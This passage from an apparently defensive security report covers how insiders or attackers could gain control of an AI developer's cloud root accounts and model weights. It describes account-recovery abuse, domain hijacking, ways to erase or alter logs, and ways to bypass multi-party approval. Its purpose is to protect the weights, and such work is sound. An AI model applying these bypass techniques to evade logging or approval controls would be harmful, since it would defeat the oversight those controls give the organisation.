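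A company registers its domain through a registrar, such as GoDaddy. The domain's records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, direct its mail to a particular server. Control of the root user therefore depends on a chain of other accounts:

1. The root password depends on an inbox.
2. The inbox depends on the company's mail administrators and on the domain.
3. The domain's mail depends on its DNS records, which the company keeps with a DNS host.
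4. The choice of DNS host depends on an account at the registrar.
5. The registrar account has its own password reset and support desk.

Suppose the hypothetical AI developer runs its email in Microsoft 365. Priya and Tom, its Global Administrators, can give themselves access to any mailbox, including the one that receives mail for the AWS root user, so they have some power over AWS even if the company never connected it to Entra ID. Whoever manages the domain registrar account also has some power over AWS. That person may work in marketing and not know that the security of the company's model weights depends partly on the domain.

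AWS also requires a second authentication factor for the root user, but a customer who has lost the device, even a physical security key, can still sign in. According to AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM*, the customer enters the password, confirms an email and answers a call to the account's registered phone number. Someone who controls both the inbox and the phone can therefore replace the other credentials. AWS advises companies to assign the two to separate groups of people, so that nobody has both.

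Giving the root email inbox and phone number to different people protects the account less than it seems to, because an ordinary administrator of the account can change the phone number. An administrator who can also read the root inbox can therefore control both. Some organizations don't attempt this separation. Wharton Computing, which runs IT for the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has a published policy of sending root emails and phone calls to members of the same team. This keeps outsiders away from both and makes recovery easy, but it relies on every member of that team being honest.

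### What each provider accepts

| Provider | Email or phone | Domain records | Other proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Enough to reset the password and get past a lost second factor | Matter only because they determine where email goes | Government ID and a notarized affidavit |
| Google | A code sent to a recovery address or number | Can be enough to reset a password | Further evidence of ownership, if support asks for it |
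| Microsoft | Self-service reset, if the company allows it | Can form part of the evidence | Checks by a specialist support team |

AWS's *Required Documentation for MFA Removal & Email Change* (2025) requires a government photo ID and an affidavit signed before a notary, which can be done online. Anyone changing the account's email address must also supply a document, such as a lease or bank statement, that links them to an address on the account. These documents establish who the person is and where they or their company is based, but not whether the company wants them to have root access.

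In 2019, AWS told customers that if a former administrator had registered their account with a personal email address, they had to ask that person for the credentials. If it was a company address, AWS suggested asking the email administrator to provide access to the inbox or pass on the reset message.

Google relies much more directly on the domain. An administrator without a recovery phone or email can prove ownership by adding a Google-specified record to the domain's DNS settings. If the automated process fails, Google's support staff may help, but they also want evidence that the person owns the data in the account. If the customer bought the domain when signing up for Google's service, a support agent handles the request instead.

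Google will promote an ordinary user to super admin if that user can prove ownership of the domain and cannot reach an administrator. It first contacts the existing administrators, which gives an active one a chance to stop the promotion. It promotes the user only if the administrators are inactive and do not respond. Otherwise, it can give them the user's contact details.

In a Microsoft tenant, another Global Administrator can usually let a locked-out colleague back in. If nobody else can, the company has to convince Microsoft's Data Protection team to restore access. A Microsoft forum moderator told a customer who had lost his second factor that this team was the only path forward (Garg, 2026). The evidence can include business documents and control of the domain. In *My kingdom for a global admin login* (CIAOPS, 2024), an administrator who locked himself out reports that the team also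 asked which domains his tenant used and who its other Global Administrator was. He wasn't sure, because he rarely used those domains or the other administrator's account.

### Recovery by company officers

These support desks usually treat the company, not its administrators, as the customer. A director with the right papers may therefore be able to regain control without any administrator's help. Suppose the developer's chief executive wants root access and Priya and Tom refuse. She could order the mail administrator to open the root inbox, or tell whoever manages the registrar account to add a DNS record. Those employees may not object, because the request may seem routine. If they refuse too, she can approach the provider as the company's legal representative.

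But legal ownership does not guarantee quick access. *Accessing account with no AWS administrator*, a post on AWS's forum, is from someone who had bought 79% of a business and become its only director. He did not know who had set up its AWS account or which email address it used, and AWS's support pages would not accept a request from his ordinary user account. In *URGENT*, another customer had reset the root password, but a former developer held the second-factor device and did not reply. The company's website had been down for more than ten days. AWS has not confirmed either story.

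Such delays inconvenience a legitimate owner, but they also give colleagues longer to notice and object if an executive is trying to bypass the company's safeguards. Google also notifies existing administrators, which helps for the same reason unless the executive has already dismissed them. Either way, the company has to trust the provider's support staff to recognize false documents and to handle genuine ones sensibly when the person presenting them is in a dispute with colleagues.

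Requiring several people to approve any use of the root user may protect an AI developer well against a dishonest administrator, but not against an officer who recovers the management account's root user. That officer can sign in without the approvals and then remove the organization's service control policies (SCPs).

### Hijacked domains

In November 2020, attackers gained control of two cryptocurrency companies' domains by deceiving GoDaddy employees. According to Krebs on Security (2020), the campaign seems to have begun around November 13 with Liquid, a trading platform. Liquid's chief executive said that GoDaddy had wrongly transferred control of its account and domain. This let the attackers change the domain's DNS records and take over several internal email accounts. They then compromised part of Liquid's infrastructure and reached its stored documents. SANS (2020), a security training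 organization, reports that the attackers also obtained some customer data.

The other company was NiceHash, a cryptocurrency service, which noticed that its traffic was going to the wrong place. It froze customer accounts for 24 hours while it restored its domain settings. The news site DIGIT reports that the attackers had redirected email in order to trigger password resets, and that none of the affected companies had reported losing money.

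The deception took place at GoDaddy, so Liquid and NiceHash could not have prevented it by training their own staff. Neither company is known to have lost a cloud root account, but Liquid's description of the incident shows that attackers can get from a registrar into a company's internal systems through email.

### Storm-2949

Attackers can also exploit account recovery without taking over a domain. In May 2026 Microsoft described how the group Storm-2949 misused self-service password reset, which lets employees choose a new password without calling the help desk. Entra ID first asks the employee to confirm the request through a method such as a phone app. Microsoft believes the attackers started resets for targeted employees and persuaded them to approve the prompts, perhaps by posing as IT support. They then replaced each employee's password and second authentication factor with their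 own, locking the employee out.

The attackers targeted IT staff and senior leaders. After searching the directory, they used the same method to take over three more accounts. Microsoft does not report that any victim was a Global Administrator, but some held powerful roles in several Azure subscriptions, and one was the Owner of a key vault, a store for passwords and other secrets. Within four minutes, the attackers had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. These apparently included the login for the company's main web application, which they had earlier tried and failed to get into. They copied data from the application, from a database and, over several days, from Azure storage.

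Storm-2949 also used a second recovery feature, which lets an Azure cloud administrator create a new administrator account on a virtual machine whose owner has lost the password. This let the attackers get into a machine without knowing its passwords. They tried to open the same vault from a virtual machine, using the machine's own identity, but that identity lacked the permission that the employee who owned the vault had.

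Microsoft's self-service reset could also use contact details from the company directory that the employee had never registered for resets. Microsoft scheduled a change for November 2026 that would limit resets to registered methods, including for administrators. This should help against someone who can edit directory entries and might enter their own phone number under a colleague's name. The change would not have stopped Storm-2949, because the victims approved the requests themselves.

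### Defences and their costs

A registry lock protects a domain against mistakes by its registrar. The registry is the organization that runs a domain ending, such as .com, and keeps the official list of which DNS host serves each domain. Once the lock is on, the registry refuses to transfer the domain or change its DNS host until it has confirmed the request, usually by phone, with people the company has named. An ordinary lock at the registrar is much weaker, because the registrar employees whom an attacker deceives can remove it.

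The registry lock does not protect individual records kept by the DNS host. If GoDaddy was also Liquid's DNS host, the attackers could have redirected Liquid's mail without any change at the registry. A company should therefore protect its DNS account as carefully as its registrar account. The lock does not make a genuine recovery through Google harder, as long as the company can still add a record at its existing DNS host. If it has lost access to that host, it must wait for the registry's checks before moving to another, and it may wait much longer if the people it named have left.

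A company can also keep root addresses on a separate domain, with a different registrar and mail provider. AWS recommends an address on the company's ordinary domain, preferably one that forwards to a group. This is convenient but gives the company's mail administrators a route to the root user. With a separate domain, Priya and Tom would no longer have that route, provided they do not also run the new mail service. But someone would have to maintain a domain that nobody uses day to day. If the company forgot to renew it, a stranger could register it and receive the root user's mail.

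The domain used for an account's recovery email should not depend on that account. In *Suspended AWS account, root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving*, a customer reports that AWS suspended their account until they submitted identity documents. AWS would send the upload link only to the root email address, but the address's domain was registered through the same account and had stopped working after the suspension. The customer had up to 90 days to resolve the problem. AWS has not confirmed the customer's report, but a company can easily avoid this problem by registering the domain elsewhere.

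Physical security keys are a strong defence against fake sign-in pages, because a key responds only to the genuine site. They do less against a fraudulent recovery request, since AWS will accept an email and a phone call in place of a lost key. Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant sign-in methods for all privileged users, but a company also has to make sure that a password reset cannot fall back on a weaker method. AWS customers can register up to eight devices for a root user so that losing one key does not lock them out, although each extra device is another that someone could steal or fail to return when they leave.

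The strongest option is to remove the credential or its self-service reset. AWS allows the first for member accounts, and Google lets a company stop super admins from resetting their own passwords. A locked-out super admin then needs another super admin's help, and if no super admin can log in, the company has to persuade Google's support staff to restore access.

The AWS management account has to keep its root user, so the company must decide who holds the inbox and the phone. To guard against an order from its executives, an AI developer could give the phone to someone who does not report to them, such as an independent board member, and prevent ordinary administrators from changing the number. A genuine recovery might then have to wait until that person is available, and an executive could still try to persuade AWS with identity documents and an affidavit.

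## Logs that administrators cannot silently alter

An officer who recovers the AWS root user can remove the rules that restrain everyone else, but may hesitate if colleagues are sure to find out. Whether they find out depends on the log, and most logs are files in a system that a super-administrator controls.

A log is trustworthy only if events reach it, people cannot delete its records quickly, if at all, and somebody can tell if a record has changed. A tool that meets one of these requirements may do nothing for the others, so a log can be impossible to delete and still omit the theft of a model.

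### Preventing deletion

Write-once storage prevents a record from being changed or deleted until a set period has passed. AWS offers it in its storage service, S3, through the Object Lock feature. A company can lock single files, which S3 calls objects, or set a default period for everything added to a storage area, called a bucket. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes.

In governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked object, but anyone with a particular permission can. A super-administrator can grant themselves that permission, so this mode does not stop them. An administrator who already has the permission could also delete a locked log by mistake, because AWS's web console automatically adds the instruction to bypass the lock.

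In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete or overwrite the object before its retention period ends. Nobody can switch the object to governance mode or shorten the period, though people with the right permission can extend it. The same restrictions prevent administrators from removing a log early if someone mistakenly set a period of 70 years instead of seven, or if the log turns out to contain personal data that the company should not have kept.

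The lock protects one version of an object. Someone can still upload a false log under the same name, and a reader who opens the file by name will see the false version. AWS explains that an ordinary delete request also succeeds, whatever the lock settings. The request adds a marker that makes the log appear to be gone, but the locked version remains. An investigator therefore has to examine every version of each file.

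An administrator can also shorten the bucket's default retention period for future records. If the company encrypts its logs with its own key, someone who destroys the key makes the logs unreadable without deleting them, as Storm-0501 tried to do in Azure. The people who control the key should therefore be different from the people whose actions are logged.

### Closing the whole account

The one exception AWS allows to compliance mode is that anyone who can delete the AWS account containing the objects can delete the objects with it. Who can delete the account depends on its type.

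| Account that holds the logs | Who can close it | Who can ask AWS to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Member account | An authorized user of the management account, or the member account's own root user | The management account |
| Management account | Its root user, after closing or removing every member account | Its root user |
| Account outside any organization | Its root user | Its root user |

Closure usually takes effect within minutes, though it can take several hours to reach every service. From then on, the customer can't access the contents unless AWS reopens the account. After 90 days, AWS closes the account permanently and deletes the contents. A customer who wants the account back must contact AWS support within those 90 days and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure.

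Suppose the AI developer keeps seven years of logs in compliance mode in a member account called Log Archive. An administrator of the management account cannot delete the logs, but can close Log Archive without knowing its root password. Investigators would lose access almost immediately, and AWS would destroy the logs three months later. A service control policy can stop Log Archive's own root user from closing the account, but such policies do not apply to the management account.

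AWS also limits how many member accounts an organization can close in 30 days. One AWS guide gives the limit as 10% of the organization's accounts, with a minimum of ten, while AWS's *CloseAccount* gives it as 250 accounts or 20%, whichever is higher. Either limit would still allow an administrator to close the one account that holds a log archive.

When an account is closed, AWS emails the address registered for its root user, and CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records the closure. These warnings help against a thief or a lone dishonest administrator, because colleagues have 90 days to ask AWS to reopen the account. They help less if an executive ordered the closure, because AWS expects the request to reopen a member account to come from the management account, whose administrators may report to that executive.

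When AWS deletes the contents of a closed account, it keeps the CloudTrail trails, which are the settings for what CloudTrail records and where it sends the records. A trail can keep delivering events after the account has closed, unless somebody deleted it first. Log files stored in the closed account do not appear to be spared. To protect them, the company needs another copy in an account that its management account does not govern.

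### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A copy of a log is useful only if people can tell which version is genuine. If the log is tamper-evident, anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of it can detect a later change.

A hash function calculates the fingerprint. It turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the fingerprint before it:

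hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry at position i, H is the hash function and || means joining the two pieces before hashing them. The last fingerprint therefore depends on every entry in the log.

A toy function makes this easy to check by hand. Each entry has a code number. To compute an entry's fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's code and keep the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Suppose Tom, one of the developer's administrators, has copied the model weights and later replaces the third entry with "Tom checks a bill", which has the code 31.

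| Entry | Code | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maya starts a job | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Tom gives himself access to the weights | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| 3. Tom copies the weights | 78, later 31 | 81 | 34 |
| 4. Tom removes his access | 23 | 90 | 61 |
| 5. The researcher opens a file | 56 | 86 | 83 |

The third fingerprint was originally 7 × 29 + 78 = 281, which gives 81. With the false entry it is 7 × 29 + 31 = 234, which gives 34. If Tom changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the stored 81 doesn't match.

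But Tom can write to the log's storage, so he can also replace the last three fingerprints with 34, 61 and 83. The altered chain then passes every check that uses only the log itself. He fails only if somebody beyond his control has kept h₅, the original 86. (With this toy function, Tom could also look for a false entry that still produces 86. SHA-256 makes that impractical.)

The person who holds the fingerprint 86 learns that the log has changed, but not where or what it used to contain. If they also hold the second fingerprint, 29, they can tell that the first two entries are intact. To recover the original entry, they need a full copy of the original log. Someone who holds only the second fingerprint cannot detect the change, because Tom altered a later entry. The company should therefore send out fingerprints often. This takes little bandwidth or storage, since each SHA-256 fingerprint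 is 32 bytes.

### Merkle trees and witnesses

To prove that an old entry belongs to a hash-chained log, the company has to produce every entry after it, which is slow when the log is long and may reveal confidential work.

Merkle trees avoid this by hashing entries in pairs. The log hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash remains. Computer scientists call that last hash the root, though it has nothing to do with root users. For a log of four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d:

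root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

To prove that the third entry is in this log, the company shows the entry and two hashes, d and H(a || b), one for each level of the tree. The checker hashes the entry to get c, joins it to d and hashes the pair, then joins the result to H(a || b) and hashes again. If the final hash matches the root the checker already holds, the entry belongs to the log.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one level to the hash tree. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similarly short proof can show that today's log is yesterday's log, unchanged, with new entries added only at the end.

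An administrator who runs the log could still keep two versions of it and show them to different people. The security team might see a version that omits the copying of the weights, while an outside auditor sees the true one. Each version has its own root, and every proof made from it is valid. The team and the auditor can discover the deception only by comparing roots.

Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the new log extends the old one. Readers reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

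Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. To pass off two conflicting logs, the administrator needs k signatures on each. The two groups of signers must share at least 2k − n witnesses, and each shared witness must have signed conflicting roots, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, the administrator therefore needs one dishonest witness if readers require three signatures, and three if they require four. But if readers require four, they will have no new root to accept whenever two witnesses are offline.

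Witnesses see only hashes, so an AI developer could recruit a competitor or a regulator as a witness without showing them the log. For the same reason, a witness cannot tell when an entry describes a theft. Witnesses also cannot restore a destroyed log. They must be independent in practice, because five witnesses on machines that the same person administers are no better than one.

### CloudTrail's signed digests

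AWS customers can get a tamper-evident log without building one. CloudTrail hashes each log file it delivers with SHA-256. Every hour it also delivers a digest file, which lists the past hour's log files with their hashes, and signs it with a private key, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. Each digest contains the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain.

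Tom could recalculate the simple hash chain, but he could not forge CloudTrail's digests, because AWS holds the signing key. With full control of the bucket, he could still delete both the logs and the digests, because CloudTrail stores them there in separate folders. If a digest is missing, AWS's checking tool reports the period it cannot validate, so an investigator would know that something was gone but not what. Locking both folders in compliance mode would prevent the deletions.

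The digests also help an investigator tell whether a log folder is empty because someone deleted the files or because CloudTrail delivered none. If the digest chain is unbroken, the investigator can establish that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period.

Somebody has to run the check, because turning on log file integrity validation only makes CloudTrail deliver the digests. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* explains that the feature is on by default for new trails created in the web console, but an administrator can turn it off. AWS's tool checks files only where CloudTrail delivered them, so an auditor who keeps copies elsewhere has to write a separate checker. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the steps.

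The company also has to trust AWS to record events truthfully, deliver them all and keep its signing key secret. Anyone who stole the key could sign false digests, much as Storm-0558 forged tokens with a Microsoft key. An auditor with copies of the earlier digests could still detect changes to older logs, but could not tell whether AWS had left out an event from the start.

### Events that never reach the log

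Locks and hashes protect only what the system has recorded. A super-administrator can stop a log, exclude particular accounts or actions from it, or send it somewhere nobody looks.

An administrator sometimes has no log entry to suppress, because CloudTrail does not record reads of individual stored files by default. It does record control-plane actions, such as policy changes. If an AI developer had not turned on the more detailed records, CloudTrail would not record someone copying the developer's model weights. AWS also keeps 90 days of control-plane actions in each account's event history, which customers cannot switch off, but this history omits file reads too.

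Nickolas Sharp could shorten how long his employer kept its log, so he did not need to stop the logging. He was the AWS cloud administrator at a maker of wireless networking equipment that prosecutors called "Company-1" and that The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* identifies as Ubiquiti. In December 2020 he used his work credentials to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, which summarizes the indictment.

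Sharp altered Ubiquiti's log retention policies to hide the theft. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that he set a one-day retention limit on the bucket where CloudTrail stored its files. CloudTrail would have kept recording, but S3 would have deleted the evidence before most investigations could begin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* adds that he renamed session files to make colleagues appear responsible.

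Ubiquiti then put Sharp on the team responding to the breach. In January 2021 he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million, and published some of the files when it refused. After the FBI searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an outsider had gained root access to the company's AWS accounts. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20% in two days. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 and received a six-year sentence that May.

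Investigators identified him through evidence that his AWS privileges did not let him alter. He had used a virtual private network (VPN) to hide his home internet address, but the connection failed during an outage. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reports that a log recorded his real address while he was copying code from GitHub, a separate company's service. Investigators also traced the VPN subscription to his PayPal account. A more careful administrator would probably have left less evidence.

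Compliance mode would have kept the logs past the one-day limit, because S3's automatic deletion rules do not permanently remove locked versions. It would not have stopped Sharp from switching off the trail or sending later logs to another bucket.

Erasing logs no longer takes much expertise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that Muneeb Akhter was still connected to a government contractor's network minutes after the contractor fired him and his brother Sohaib in February 2025. According to the indictment, he deleted about 96 databases of government information in under an hour. Three minutes after his first command, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs, and later asked how to clear every event log on a Windows server.

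The indictment alleges that the brothers deleted event logs. A jury has since convicted Sohaib Akhter on charges relating to the deletions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors could still list many of the commands and the minute each was run, so some record of them must have survived.

If an outside auditor expects a digest every hour and none arrives, someone should investigate. This check catches an administrator who stops the whole log but not one who excludes a single account, since the other records keep coming. To detect the missing records, the auditor needs a second source to compare with the log, such as a network provider's measurement of how much data left the company.

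Web browsers use a stricter method that makes recording a condition of use. The major browsers reject a website's certificate unless it comes with signed promises from the operators of public Merkle-tree logs to include it. Someone who issues a certificate in secret therefore gains little. An AI developer could have its training machines refuse any program that lacks proof of an entry in the log, but an administrator who could reconfigure the machines could remove the requirement.

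### An outside copy and an outside reader

Suppose Tom also administers the developer's AWS management account. Even without outside help, compliance mode stops him from deleting individual records early, and if he closes the account, the logs survive for another 90 days. AWS's signatures stop him from rewriting the logs undetected, but only if somebody checks them. A hash chain that the company keeps to itself does not restrain him. No lock or signature prevents him from stopping or narrowing the recording of later events.

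An outside auditor could close some of these gaps by continuously receiving a copy of the logs and storing it with another cloud provider, in an account that the auditor owns and pays for. If Tom closed Log Archive, the auditor would still have the evidence, and if he changed an old entry, it would no longer match the auditor's copy. If he stopped the log, the last entry in the copy would probably show that he had done so. The auditor would not know what he did next, so the copy's value would depend on how quickly they noticed that the log had stopped and whether anyone acted.

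Ubiquiti unknowingly included the thief among the people investigating a theft. A company has much the same problem if its security team reports to a chief executive who is under suspicion. The auditor's contract should therefore name someone outside management, such as an independent board member, whom the auditor can alert. The chief executive could cancel the contract, but the auditor would notice that the records had stopped arriving and could tell the named person.

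## Requiring several people to approve root-level actions

An auditor with a copy of the developer's logs can discover that Tom copied the model weights, but only afterwards. Multi-party authorization could stop him from copying them, because it blocks an action until a set number of people have approved it.

A company can enforce such a rule with an approval workflow or a split key. In an approval workflow, a program that can carry out the action does so only after enough people approve. Anyone who can change the program or its settings can get around the rule. With a split key, the company encrypts something valuable and divides the key among several people, none of whom can decrypt it alone. No administrator can remove this requirement by changing settings. But a split key protects only things that need a secret key, and the protection ends when the holders put the key back together.

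### Splitting a key

In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret, such as a key, among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. This is better than cutting the key in half and giving the halves to two people. Each of them would then have much less left to guess, and if either lost their half, nobody could use the key.

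Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks another number at random, here 3, and uses both to define a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11

"Mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which the company gives to nobody. The shares are the values at the next three points:

- Priya gets f(1) = 10.
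- Tom gets f(2) = 13 mod 11 = 2.
- Maya gets f(3) = 16 mod 11 = 5.

Two points determine a line, so any two people can find its value at x = 0. From Priya's point to Tom's, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 mod 11, so one step back from Priya's share is 10 − 3 = 7. Tom and Maya also find a step of 3, and two steps back from Tom's share is 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 mod 11. Priya and Maya are two steps apart and their values differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 mod 11, so each step is 3 and they also get 7.

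Priya alone can't narrow the secret down. If it were 0, the step would have to be 10, and if it were 1, the step would have to be 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits her share with exactly one step, and the company chose the step at random, so all 11 remain equally likely, however fast her computer is. Real keys are far too long to guess, unlike a number below 11. To require three people instead of two, the company uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

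The scheme does not protect the secret from whoever creates the shares, because that person knows it from the start.

### Regenerating a Vault root token

HashiCorp's Vault, a program in which companies keep passwords and encryption keys, uses Shamir's scheme. Vault encrypts everything it stores and by default splits the key that unlocks this data into five shares, any three of which are enough. Whoever holds a root token is Vault's super-administrator and can take any action in it. HashiCorp advises customers to revoke the first root token once they have set Vault up and to create another only when they need one.

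Creating a new one takes several people:

1. Someone starts the process and receives a one-time password.
2. Three holders each enter their share, from their own computers if they like.
3. Vault combines the shares and checks that they produce the right key.
4. Vault creates a root token and scrambles it with the one-time password, so that only the person who started the process can read it.

This protects well against a single dishonest holder or a thief who steals one share. But the three holders approve a token rather than a particular action, and whoever receives it can do anything in Vault until somebody revokes it. The holders should therefore agree in advance what the token is for and watch the log while it exists.

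Splitting the key among several holders also fully protects the data only while Vault is locked. Once Vault is unlocked, the key is in its memory, and software checks control whether it issues a root token. Somebody with full control of the server could then try to read the key from memory without the help of any holder.

Many companies also let a cloud key service unlock Vault automatically, so that it can restart without three key holders. The holders then get "recovery keys" instead. Three of these are still enough to authorize a new root token, but they cannot decrypt anything. Decryption depends on the cloud service, so a cloud administrator who can use that service and read Vault's storage could decrypt the data alone.

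Setup is another weak point because Vault, by default, shows all five shares to the person who sets it up. The company can avoid this by having Vault encrypt each share for its intended holder before displaying it.

### How many approvers to require

Suppose a company has n approvers and requires k of them, and each has a probability p of being corrupted, whether by a thief, a bribe or a threat. If these events are independent, the chance that at least k approvers are corrupted is

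P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With three approvals required out of five and a 5% chance for each person, this gives

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. A single administrator with the same 5% chance is more than 40 times as likely to be corrupted. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has good figures for it.

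The most doubtful assumption is that the approvers are independent. Five approvers who share a manager can all receive the same order. If there is a 1% chance that a common cause compromises all five, the risk rises from about 0.12% to about 1.1% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012).

Approvers are also sometimes ill, on holiday or asleep. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, the same formula gives a chance of about 0.86% that at least three of the five are away at once, which locks the company out until enough of them return.

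| Approvals required out of five | Enough approvers corrupted | The same, with a 1% common cause | Too few available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

When a single cause can corrupt several approvers at once, raising the threshold from three of five to four barely reduces the risk of corruption but makes a lockout more than nine times as likely. An AI developer worried about orders from its chief executive would gain more by replacing some approvers with people who do not report to her. If only two of the five reported to her, she could not order enough approvals to meet a threshold of three.

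### Editing the list of approvers

These figures assume that an attacker has to corrupt the approvers the company chose. Suppose Tom can edit the list of approvers. He creates three accounts, adds them to the list, submits his request and approves it from each account. The software counts accounts, so the request meets the threshold even though only one person has approved it.

Tom can now meet the approval threshold alone. If he has the same 5% chance of being corrupted as everyone else, the risk rises from 0.12% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012, or about 5.1%. Raising the threshold to four or five would not help, because he could create more accounts. Anyone who can lower the threshold or sign in as the approvers has the same power.

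AWS's Multi-party approval feature limits an administrator's control over the team of approvers. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, an administrator chooses the first approvers and the number of approvals required. Once all of those approvers have accepted, changing the team's members or the number of approvals required, or deleting the team, needs the team's approval. A team must have three to 20 approvers and require at least two approvals.

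The drawback is that a team could lose too many members to approve replacements. AWS treats silence as rejection and closes each request after 24 hours, so approvers who have left or stopped reading their email count as rejecting every request. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes a test request that administrators can send to find these approvers while enough others remain to approve replacements.

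Protecting the list of approvers does not stop someone from impersonating them. AWS approvers sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's staff sign-in service, whose administrators can reset credentials. In February 2026, AWS began requiring each approver to confirm a vote with a six-digit code sent by email, to stop those administrators from voting as other people (AWS, 2026). This should work if the administrators cannot read the approvers' mail or redirect the codes. At the hypothetical developer, Priya and Tom can open any mailbox, so the codes would not stop them if they also ran Identity Center.

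### What the vendors' features cover

AWS protects its approval teams better than the other vendors do, but lets them approve very little. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations in only two services. One stores backups, and the other, Payment Cryptography, manages the keys that banks and shops use to process payments. In Payment Cryptography, a customer can require approval before anyone, even someone who already has permission, imports a root certificate, which determines whose keys the service trusts (AWS, 2026). The list does not include editing a service control policy, closing an account or signing in as root, so an administrator of the management account can do all the damage described earlier without anyone else's approval.

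The backup feature still helps against a super-administrator. If an attacker controls the company's main account, the approval team can let a separate recovery account reach the backups. The attacker also cannot remove the team from a backup vault without the team's approval.

Google's approval feature for Workspace, its office suite, covers more of the actions a super admin might abuse. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* lists changes to two-step verification, account recovery and trusted outside identity providers, as well as domain-wide delegation, which lets an application act as any user. A reviewer has three days to respond.

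Google leaves the feature off by default and offers it only to customers with at least two super admins. Any super admin can turn it off, and Google's instructions for doing so include no approval step. New changes then take effect without review. Google's list of protected actions also doesn't include appointing a super admin, so a dishonest super admin could probably create a second super admin account and use it to approve their own requests.

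Some requests made by software also need no approval. Google (2025) extended its approval requirement to exports from Google Vault, its archive for legal cases, but exempted exports requested by a program. Someone could therefore copy the archive without approval by writing a short program.

Since June 2025, Google has also required anyone who reviews a change to a security setting to have permission to change that setting themselves (Google, 2025). This keeps people who do not understand a change from approving it, but it makes independent approval harder. For example, the developer would have to make a board member a super admin before that person could review requests for domain-wide delegation.

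In Microsoft Entra ID, approval applies when someone activates a temporary role, not to each action they take with it. Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, can require approval for individual actions. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, a company can require a second administrator to approve changes to apps, scripts, device settings and Intune roles, as well as commands that wipe a device. With this feature on, the hypothetical developer's device-management administrator would need a colleague's approval before installing software on Priya's or Tom's laptop.

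Global Administrators also need approval for changes in Intune, but they can easily bypass this requirement. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, points out that a Global Administrator can create a second account, add it to the group of approvers and use it to approve their own request. This works because the group is an ordinary security group in Entra ID, where Intune's approval rules do not apply.

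In April 2026, Reinhard also warned that applications with their own credentials could skip approval entirely. Microsoft's Intune now holds an application's changes until a person approves them, and a company needs a second administrator's consent to exempt an application.

| Service | What needs approval | What escapes it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Access to some backups and changes to trust in payment keys | Everything else, including control of the organization | The approval team |
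| Google Workspace | Sign-in settings, domain-wide delegation and some others | Appointing super admins; legal exports requested by programs | Any super admin |
| Entra ID | Activating a temporary role | People who hold the role permanently; actions taken after activation | An administrator who can edit the role's settings |
| Intune | Wipes, apps, scripts, roles and settings | Reading data; exempted applications | Probably two administrators, or one Global Administrator with two accounts |

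The Intune entry is uncertain because Microsoft includes the approval rules among the things that approval can protect, but its instructions for deleting a rule after customers lock themselves out don't mention a second administrator. A lockout can happen when a company requires approval for role changes before giving its approvers the role they need, because nobody can then approve giving them that role.

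Intune also does not notify approvers of new requests. The person who makes an urgent request has to contact them, which creates pressure to approve quickly.

### The Stryker wipe

On March 11, 2026, attackers disrupted Stryker, a large US maker of medical devices, by abusing the Intune system that managed its employees' devices. That day, Stryker told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that it was still investigating and did not yet know the impact. It told customers in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the incident had not affected any of its products.

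The Record reports that Stryker told the SEC the attack involved no ransomware or malware. According to The HIPAA Journal (2026), the company later confirmed that the attackers had used a malicious file to abuse Intune, and that the disruption to manufacturing, ordering and shipping had materially reduced its first-quarter earnings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers wiped thousands of devices and that Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility.

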